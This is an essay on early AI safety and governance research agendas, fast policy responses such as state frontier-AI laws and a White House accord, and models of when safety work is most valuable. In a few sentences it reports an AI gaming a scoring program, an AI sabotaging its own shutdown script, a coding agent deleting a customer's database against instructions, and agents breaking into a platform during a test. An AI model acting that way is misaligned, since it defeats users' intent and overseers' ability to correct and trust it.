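| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one | Central: coding models sometimes pass tests without doing the task |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone because it can't ask people about every object | Central: people must judge work they can't easily check |
| Distributional shift | Use factory cleaning methods in an office | Active, with more attention to deliberate attacks and to models that behave differently when tested |
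| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The problem remains, but researchers have mostly dropped the early methods |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Less central, though agents that learn by using real software are reviving it |

Of the problems on the agenda, reward hacking has remained the most relevant. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write faster code. The model instead found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it.

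The work on side effects shows how a problem can outlast the methods proposed for it. One idea was to penalise the robot by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the world's present state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw that this robot would resist every change, including changes made by people. A better penalty would compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

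Researchers then worked on side effects in small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one test from the AI Safety Gridworlds suite, in which a program has to reach a location without making an irreversible change on the way. Language models made much of this mathematics less relevant, because they learn from their training text that people dislike broken vases. Getting them to act on what they have learned is harder. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

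Within a year of the paper, Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of its authors, had helped develop a method of training on human judgements that was later used to train ChatGPT. This was progress on scalable oversight, but it is weak evidence that the agenda changed anyone's plans, since the people who wrote down the problem were probably going to work on it anyway.

Thousands of later works cite the paper, but this is also weak evidence that it changed what researchers do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites it alongside a newer list of unsolved problems to introduce a discussion of safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of its problems with real cases to look for what the framework misses. Other researchers may cite it to link work they had already planned with a fashionable subject.

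Citations are least informative for distributional shift and safe exploration, because both already had a sizable literature in 2016. Reward hacking and side effects had been studied much less, so a rise in work on them is better evidence that the agenda changed what researchers did. Myers's method could be used to measure this redirection by scoring how much each citing author's new papers differ from their old ones. Scoring similar researchers who never cited the paper would help estimate how much the citing authors' work would have changed anyway.

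### The agenda for AI governance

Dafoe's first draft dates from July 2017. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he says that almost a dozen people were working with him at Oxford while he wrote it. He divided the subject into what AI could do, how companies and governments would compete over it, and what arrangements people would ideally want. He avoided ranking the questions because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests.

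Researchers are still working on many of his questions in 2026. They measure and forecast AI progress, survey public opinion, study AI's effect on jobs, and look for ways to verify that rival countries are keeping an agreement. He also described a company realising that it could reach superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, and several forecasters now expect something close to this.

Other parts of Dafoe's agenda are out of date. He wrote that scholarly attention to the AI revolution was negligible, which is no longer true. His list of strategically important abilities began with lie detection and ended with "potentially AI research itself", which many people now plan around. His table of contents has no separate heading for computer chips, which became a main subject of AI policy after the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022.

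The people Dafoe thanked for their help with the agenda include Helen Toner, Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. They were in the field before the agenda came out, so it can't have recruited them, though discussing it may have shaped what they did next.

Funding also helped the field grow. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* lists the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Nobody has separated the research agenda's effect on the field's later growth from the effect of those grants.

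### Forethought's agenda for an intelligence explosion

A more recent attempt is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a small research organisation. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in about a decade. Besides AI escaping human control, they expect challenges that include new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, competition for resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that might deserve moral consideration.

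MacAskill and Moorhouse said in March 2025 that the paper set out the kind of work Forethought was likely to do. The most visible results have come from Forethought itself, whose researchers published a long report in April 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power, one of the paper's challenges. That report came out only a month later and must have been under way already, so the agenda described the project more than it caused it. There is little public evidence so far that outside researchers have changed topic because of the paper, but eighteen months is a short time for that, and private conversations or grant applications would leave no public trace.

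One reader, Greg Colbourn, objected that the whole list assumes, without proof, that people will be able to control superintelligent AI. If they can't, the other challenges never arise. He wanted a global moratorium and noted that the paper never mentioned one.

Moorhouse replied that the other work keeps some value even for pessimists. Suppose two people put the chance of an AI takeover at 60% and 1% but otherwise agree. The first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does, and the other work about 0.4 times as highly (40/99, the ratio of their chances of avoiding a takeover). Colbourn put the chance of takeover at about 90%, which lowers the 0.4 to about 0.1. He added that the only way to prevent a takeover was to stop building AI systems capable of one, which would make the other work redundant.

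The calculation is right, but it compares two people, not the ways either could divide their time. Someone who shares Colbourn's estimate has good reason to choose a different agenda.

### Agendas written for the wrong technology

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014, when nobody knew what kind of system would lead to advanced AI. They asked how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics, and trust a more capable successor. They pictured an agent with explicit goals and hoped to describe it mathematically before anyone built it. Language models are instead large networks trained to predict text, and any goals they may have are not written down where researchers can read them.

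In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the institute's work as more philosophical than their own and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. By contrast, they chose problems that people could experiment on immediately. They too wrote mainly about robots that learn by trial and error, but they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

Defenders of the institute's agenda reply that it was never meant to fit a particular technology. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to working out the laws of motion before aiming a rocket at the moon. Engineers who don't understand orbits will miss, whatever engine they use. On this view, the success of language models makes the theory more necessary, because companies are now building powerful systems that nobody understands.

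One part of the agenda supports this reply. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build a system that would let people correct it or switch it off. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, so the question applied to a technology that Soares and Fallenstein had not foreseen. The agenda's mathematics has transferred much less well, and developers mostly rely on training and testing instead.

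In 2024 the institute shifted its main effort to warning governments and the public, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough.

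## What can rapid action achieve, and what does it depend on?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shift from mathematics to public warnings was part of a wider move towards work with immediate effects. Since 2023, people seeking quick results have helped to set up a government institute in about six months and pass a state law in eight weeks. They have also published a famous letter that no company followed. The successes drew heavily on drafts, contacts and expertise that had taken years to build, and even quick decisions can take a long time to change what AI companies do.

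### The case for acting now

In August 2026, some advisers on AI policy careers argued that AI has invalidated an assumption behind most career advice, which is that the world will look much the same when people finish their training as when they began it. If that were true, a person's impact would build up fairly evenly over thirty years or more, and a few unproductive years at the start would matter little. The advisers think that most of what a person achieves may now depend on a few short, unpredictable opportunities, and that a large body of work may be obsolete before it is finished.

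They compare the situation to March 2020, when years of pandemic planning suddenly mattered, but so did unprepared people who were in the right place and reacted quickly. They think AI companies may be able to fully automate their own research in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance of this within one year. They therefore treat the next one to four years as critical. They also think past failures are now poor evidence of what can succeed. By August, officials were discussing ideas they would have dismissed four months earlier.

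Long study is much harder to justify if most of a career's impact depends on a few early openings. Suppose a student could achieve two units of impact in each of the next 30 years. Six years of study would use up 12 of those 60 units, so to increase her total impact, it would have to make her other 24 years more than 25% more productive. If 80% of the 60 units instead depended on the next four years, study would have to make her later years more than five times as productive. If the share were only 30%, about one and a half times would be enough. The argument for acting quickly is therefore only as strong as the claim that a few openings hold most of a career's impact, and nobody can measure that share in advance.

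The autumn's evidence made more people take the claim seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that, after METR's November report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Geoffrey Irving, who used to lead research at Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Reed, summarizing an interview with Irving, reports that he wants to slow AI development now because he sees no compelling evidence that the companies' alignment plans will survive the step from human-level to superhuman systems. Mowshowitz himself thinks many people have overreacted.

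The career advisers still value preparation, as long as it is broad and leaves people free to drop their current work when an opportunity comes. The response to the pandemic supports both points. In Britain, Peter Horby and Martin Landray enrolled the first patient in their RECOVERY trial nine days after drafting its protocol. About a hundred days later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Both had spent years running trials, and British hospitals already had research staff who could switch to the new disease.

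The COVID Tracking Project needed much less preparation than a clinical trial. Two journalists at *The Atlantic* and a data scientist began compiling American testing figures in March 2020 because the federal government was not publishing complete ones. Officials and researchers soon relied on the project's figures. General skills were enough for an urgent, easily defined task that nobody else had taken on.

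### Why openings favour people with a plan

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the standard account of such openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after about 250 interviews with people in and around the US government. He built on a 1972 theory that problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

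Kingdon described three "streams". In the first, officials come to see some situation as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for unrelated reasons. In the third, elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do. A major change becomes possible when all three come together in what he called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting.

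Most opportunities for policy change go unused. Preparation matters because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so specialists may need to produce a solution before politicians want one.

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, in a passage quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He thought that only an actual or perceived crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until a crisis came. The best-known example is the Chicago-trained economists in Chile, who had their programme ready before the 1973 coup. Their example also shows the danger that a ready plan may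 be bad or lack public support. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), Naomi Klein accused Friedman's followers of using crises to impose policies that voters would have rejected.

Kingdon's theory is easy to apply once a law has passed, because anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood somewhere in its history. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars use the approach superficially because its concepts are so flexible. A fair test has to include failed efforts and should identify which of the three streams was missing.

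### Britain's AI Safety Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written earlier editions of the *State of AI Report* with Nathan Benaich, became its chair in June. Hogarth later wrote that when he arrived, the department employed only one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. In early November, just over six months after the announcement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park.

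The people Hogarth recruited had trained for much longer. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, led a machine-learning group at Oxford. David Krueger, who also worked with the taskforce, ran one at Cambridge. Jade Leung had completed a doctorate at Oxford, helped run GovAI and worked on governance at OpenAI. Irving, who joined soon afterwards, had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano sat on the advisory board, and the taskforce worked with the small testing group that later became METR.

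Speed and political backing mattered a lot. Sunak's support brought money and access to company leaders, and Hogarth persuaded people to leave well-paid jobs within weeks. But he could not have trained people like Leung or Irving in six months.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the AI safety field. Google DeepMind was already based in London, so the government could have hired capable machine-learning researchers anyway. They would probably have taken longer to decide what to test, and might have paid less attention to dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a weapon. This is a plausible guess, but Britain's experience can't confirm it.

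Ministers could create the institute quickly without legislation, but they could not give it the legal power to demand a model from a company, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The United States announced its own AI safety institute the same week. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness.

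### The pause letter and California's vetoed bill

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, started the AI company xAI the same year.

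The letter did draw political attention. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own letter calling for an international summit. Britain held one seven months later. It is impossible to say how much the pause letter contributed, because governments were also reacting to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in May.

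The letter was quick to write, but its organisers had been building a network for years. The institute ran the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and in 2017 collected thousands of signatures for a set of AI principles. In Kingdon's terms, the letter helped make AI risk a recognised problem, but it came without a workable proposal. Nobody had agreed how to check whether a company had stopped training.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a far more detailed proposal. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut those models down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 after heavy lobbying on both sides. He objected that it covered large, expensive models even when they were used for harmless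 purposes, and ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous.

Newsom also asked a group of academics to recommend something better. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote a newer bill, SB 53, to follow much of it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown or audit requirement.

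The connection between this failure and the later success is unusually clear, since the same senator wrote both bills and the academics began their work because of the veto. The process took about 20 months and produced a weaker law. That is slow for someone who expects transformative AI in two years, but much faster than founding an academic field.

### An Illinois law in eight weeks

Other states could then copy the text. Illinois legislators announced their version, SB 315, on 13 May 2026, and the state senate soon passed it by 52 votes to 5 (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Both houses had approved it by 29 May (BillTrack50, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, 54 days after the announcement.

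Part of the speed came from a procedural shortcut. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows that legislators replaced the whole text of a January 2025 bill on predatory lending. Work on the law had also begun before May. BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026) records a separate bill with the same title, which was introduced on 3 February and never left the senate. Counted from that date, the law took five months.

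Most of the content was older still. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main addition was a yearly independent audit. New York had required only a single audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it (Carson, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Wiener had already proposed yearly audits two years earlier, in SB 1047.

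The bill also had industry support. Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois to help create a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the approach, calling it "reverse federalism". Anthropic supported the bill. Companies that already had to comply in California and New York had little to lose from a nearly identical third law, though the trade group TechNet objected to the audits.

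A similar draft failed in Utah. HB 286, written by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader to oppose it. The problem and the proposal were much the same as in Illinois, but Utah's Republican legislature had more reason than Illinois's Democratic one to listen to a Republican president. Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote, so he may be able to try again.

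The comparison suggests that a good draft allows a legislature to move quickly but can't persuade legislators to do so. Two states are too few to show how often each outcome would occur.

Unlike the letters, the Illinois law will bind companies. According to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which are up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for repeated ones. Congress could still override the law. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that in November Pritzker asked the incoming Democratic Congress to write national rules that build on state laws and leave them in place.

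The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would instead stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stand. Her wording would probably preserve the Illinois audits, but legislators and courts would still have to decide which laws count as more protective.

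### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could advance AI faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress across the industry. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

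More than 1,100 people had signed by the first day, so the organisers must have collected names privately beforehand, though it is unclear for how long. The statement's authority came from the signatories' positions, which most could not have gained quickly. Most of the well-known people who signed the pause letter three years earlier worked outside the leading AI companies.

The employees asked for less than the pause letter had, and they acknowledged that they lacked a proposal. Their statement says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI, so a government that wanted to act on it immediately would have had to start with research.

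The statement is not binding, but some companies have started to suggest tools themselves. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models had improved over time and proposed using perplexity to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If every company published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether progress had slowed as promised. But OpenAI's figures cover only the first stage of training, and later stages can also make a model much more capable.

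In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described a new essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that set out five elements AI legislation should include, along with steps Anthropic had already taken by itself. OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, had said in his comment on the July statement that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms like this before the government got involved.

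It is unclear whether the employees caused any of it. In the same month as the statement, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, which gave every company a strong reason to look responsible. The statement probably made it easier for executives to publicly discuss slowing down, because so many senior staff had signed it, but the available evidence can't separate that effect from that of the break-in.

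### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge.

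It is unclear who wrote the page or how long they took. The administration had done some earlier work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. The accord's structure is much older. Mondaq observes that banks and public companies already use internal controls, independent testing and board supervision. Lawyers and executives could agree on that structure quickly because they knew it from other industries.

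This illustrates both Friedman's remark and the weakness of relying on whatever idea is available. Accountants have detailed standards for what a financial auditor must check, but the accord has no equivalent for AI and doesn't specify who the auditors should be.

On 3 December, representatives of the companies met Trump's AI task force and set dates for several of the steps in the agreement, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No authority can punish a company that misses a date, but public deadlines allow journalists and legislators to check which companies have done what they promised.

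### How soon quick decisions take effect

A law or agreement made in weeks may take years to affect the companies. The table lists the steps scheduled under the Illinois law and by the White House.

| Due | What should happen | Legally enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies in the accord form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce controls | No |
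| 1 January 2027 | Most of the Illinois law takes effect, including the reporting of serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | The accord's minimum internal standards are in place, and independent board committees aim to have met | No |
| About 1 February 2027 | Trump's Super Intelligence Force reports on AI's risks and opportunities | No |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois requirements for safety plans and yearly audits take effect | Yes |

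Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the two Illinois dates, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the first one late in the year. The audits, the most demanding part of the law, will therefore begin almost 20 months after legislators announced the bill. That will be too late if automated researchers replace human ones in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think they probably will. The audits could still matter a great deal if Ord's median of 2038 is closer to the truth.

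The accord's auditors are due to start a year earlier, but they will have no legal standard to apply. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois, in an article carried by CBS News, that nobody has done this type of audit before. She worried that a seal of approval would reassure people who didn't know what the auditor had examined. Her association represents technology companies and would prefer federal rules, but her concern is still reasonable.

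It also points to a small policy window. Six companies need auditors and minimum standards within about two months, and anyone who can already test whether a model stays within its permitted systems could help them. Someone who starts designing such a test in December will probably miss these deadlines, but could have it ready for Illinois in 2028.

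## Which kinds of work are worth more early, and which late?

Most plans to influence transformative AI have no fixed date by which the work will be needed, unlike an audit test for the Illinois law, which companies will need in 2028. People therefore have to judge which work gains value from an early start and which should wait until the danger is closer. Toby Ord gave a well-known answer in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

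### Five effects of timing

Only one of the five effects Ord described favours waiting. He called it *nearsightedness*, because people see distant dangers less clearly than close ones. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another danger mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. She could have achieved more by doing the work later, once she knew what mattered most.

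*Course setting* means checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. This work is worth more early because, if a movement is training specialists for the wrong danger, every year of delay wastes more training.

*Self-improvement* is worth more early because people have longer to use what they gain. For example, a degree is worth more at the beginning of a career than near the end. Ord also included political influence and better-run organisations in this category, as long as the improvement lasts and takes little effort to maintain.

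*Growth* is work that produces more labour or money later. Savings in the stock market might double in two or three decades. Recruiting can bring faster growth because recruits bring in others. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This growth slows once the people easiest to persuade have joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

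*Serial depth* is the number of stages that must be done in order. Even with more builders, a crew can't start the tenth floor of a building before the ninth. Research may work the same way, but Ord was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

He concluded that people should build general resources first and do most research on specific dangers later. Poor early understanding of the danger matters less for money, political influence and committed supporters, because a movement can redirect them once it understands the danger better. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement-building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, then to specialist technical work.

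Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value. He offered these numbers as plausible guesses, without data.

He also made exceptions for early research that helps people decide whether a danger is credible, makes the subject respectable to academics, or gives a movement something to raise money for. A reader of the essay put this more strongly, arguing that interesting research attracts other researchers, whereas people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk.

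### What changes when there is less time

Ord's 25 to 35 years came from a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. The experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, just two years before 2040, so the time left has shrunk by more than half mainly because twelve years have passed.

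His 2014 plan gave priority to general preparation "over the next decade" and to specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so the plan now supports a shift towards specific research, even for someone who has never moved their forecast for transformative AI earlier.

The table applies the five effects to shorter periods. The growth figures are arithmetic, and the other entries are rough judgements.

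| Effect | 25 years left | 12 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Strong reason to delay specific research | Weaker, though new kinds of AI may still appear | Weak, since researchers can test systems close to the dangerous ones |
| Course setting | Worth years of study | Worth months | Worth days or weeks |
| Self-improvement | Long training has decades to pay off | Training must pay off within a few years | Only quick training is useful |
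| Growth at 20% a year | 95-fold | 9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Serial depth | Long projects can wait a little | Long projects must start now | Too late for long projects |

Growth work loses the most value as the time left shrinks. At 20% growth a year, one hour of work takes about 25 years to become a hundred, which is roughly Ord's entire original period. A recruiter with three years left can't rely on recruits bringing in others.

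Some slow projects can still be worthwhile when transformative AI seems close, since it may arrive late and some work for that case has to begin early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of developing a strong AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time.

### Why direct work may be worth more now

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for doing more direct work early, on the grounds that an extra unit of work helps more if AI arrives soon, because fewer other people will have had time to contribute. Ord added a note about this argument after finishing his essay and thought it could have a large effect.

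Suppose nobody knows whether making AI safe will take 100 researcher-years or 100,000, and a difficulty between 100 and 1,000 seems as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000 or between 10,000 and 100,000. If researchers supply *N* researcher-years before the risk arrives, the chance that this is enough is:

chance of success = ln(N/100) / ln(100,000/100)

Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years raises the chance by a third, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. Returns are therefore *logarithmic*, meaning that each tenfold increase in labour adds the same amount. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve:

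value of one more unit = 1 / (N × ln 1,000)

The logarithm of 1,000 is fixed, so the value is proportional to 1/N.

Now suppose people supply one unit of labour this year and the yearly amount grows by 20%. After *T* years the total is:

N = 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2^(T−1) = (1.2^T − 1) / 0.2

The total is about 7.4 units if the risk arrives after 5 years and 187 if it arrives after 20. One more unit is therefore worth about 25 times as much in the early case.

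The argument depends on uncertainty about the date. A reader of Ord's essay suggested working sooner to do a larger share of the total. Another replied that solving the easy problems first leaves only hard ones for everybody else, so the two effects cancel out. The reply is correct if everyone knows the date. With a known 20-year deadline, a unit of work adds 1/187 whether someone supplies it in the first year or the last. But if the risk might arrive in year five, work planned for year ten may come too late, while work done now helps in either case.

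The 25-fold advantage depends heavily on how fast labour grows and how quickly returns diminish. In the last column below, the chance of success rises with the square root of labour, so returns diminish more slowly.

| Yearly growth in labour | Total after 5 years | Total after 20 years | Early advantage, logarithmic returns | Early advantage, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 20 | 4 times | 2 times |
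| 10% | 6.1 | 57 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 20% | 7.4 | 187 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 30% | 9.0 | 630 | 70 times | 8 times |

Recent estimates of growth in the AI safety field are between about 20% and 40% a year, but few fields could keep that up for two decades. The calculation also leaves out past labour. If the field had been growing at 20% for a long time, it would already have about five units, which cuts the advantage from 25 to 15.

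The calculation depends just as much on two other assumptions. The first is that the problem is equally hard, and today's work equally relevant, in both cases. The second is that returns diminish from the start. If safety instead requires a large minimum effort, an extra unit of work might achieve almost nothing in the five-year case because the total would still fall short of that minimum.

### Putting numbers on early and late arrival

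Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years after 2015. He multiplied three ratios:

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon ÷ relevance if later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

He asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these medians, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. However, the lowest answers multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150, so the conclusion depends heavily on whose estimates are used.

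This version assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that raising the total work done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher forever. With logarithmic returns, that 1% then brings the same benefit whenever AI arrives, so an extra unit of work matters most where the least has been done so far. The researchers' median estimate was that the later case had already received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work for late arrival comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

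Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions. He concluded from them that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people preparing for late arrival should focus on attracting others. He also suspected that people were neglecting early arrival, partly because few would spend twenty years on something that would probably look foolish afterwards.

The probability estimate is out of date. "Soon" meant before 2035, and the Metaculus median in July 2026 was October 2032. For anyone who accepts that forecast, the figure of 0.22 rises to above 1. If the other estimates stayed the same, the first version would favour work for early arrival by at least 15 to 1 and the second by at least 3 to 1. The second advantage is probably smaller in practice, because much of the safety work since 2015 has studied systems that could lead to early arrival.

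Ord's tenfold guess and the 1/N rule can both be right, and together they give a rough test. Suppose AI will arrive in either 5 or 20 years, with labour growing at 20%. Movement-building now produces ten units of later work if AI takes 20 years and nothing if it takes five. Direct work now produces one unit, which is too specific to be much use after 20 years. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the two are equally valuable when:

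p / 7.4 = (1 − p) × 10 / 187

Direct work is therefore better when *p* is above a threshold of just over 28%, and movement-building is better below it. If movement-building produces only five units, the threshold falls to about 17%. Real choices are less clear-cut because good direct work also attracts recruits, and a quick recruit can help within five years.

### A model of when to spend money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a detailed model for funders. A single funder controls all the money that donors have set aside for AI risk, and each year decides how much to save, how much to spend on safety research and how much to spend on influence over AI developers. With the default inputs, the main equations are:

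change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = c × (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence

The factor *c* falls over time as more groups compete to influence developers. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparation, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. A computer searches for the schedule that maximizes this chance, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates.

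Cook and Corlouer found that the best share of the money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030 depended on the forecast and on how hard it is to make AGI safe. The ranges below reflect slightly different figures in their text.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

By one estimate, funders were then spending at most 3% a year. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part, but a funder with eight years must try to reach it immediately.

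Good timing matters less in this model than in Ord's essay. The best schedule does 12–39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median date is 2030, and 2–12% better if it is 2050. These gains are small partly because returns diminish sharply. Ten times the spending in a year buys only about twice as much research, so moving money between years changes the total less than one might expect.

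Several of the inputs are out of date.

| Input in 2022 | What has changed | Effect on the best spending rate now |
|---|---|---|
| Median AGI date of 2040 | Metaculus moved to October 2032 | Higher |
| $4 billion available | Much of the wealth behind this estimate disappeared | Lower, unless other donors have replaced it |
| Money grows 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% within ten years | Past growth was much slower without the lost wealth | Lower |

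The change in the date probably matters most. The model's 2030 forecast was eight years away, while the Metaculus date is now about six years away. In the medium case, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raised the best rate from 12% to 30%.

Cook and Corlouer attributed $32.3 billion to donors in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His company collapsed within three weeks after they published this estimate. Without his fortune, the movement's money would have grown by about 6–7% a year since 2015, instead of the 21% they calculated. Gains on donors' Anthropic shares may have replaced much of the loss. If the money has recovered, the case for spending quickly is stronger.

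The funder also discounts later success by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought this rate was far too high. A lower rate would favour more saving.

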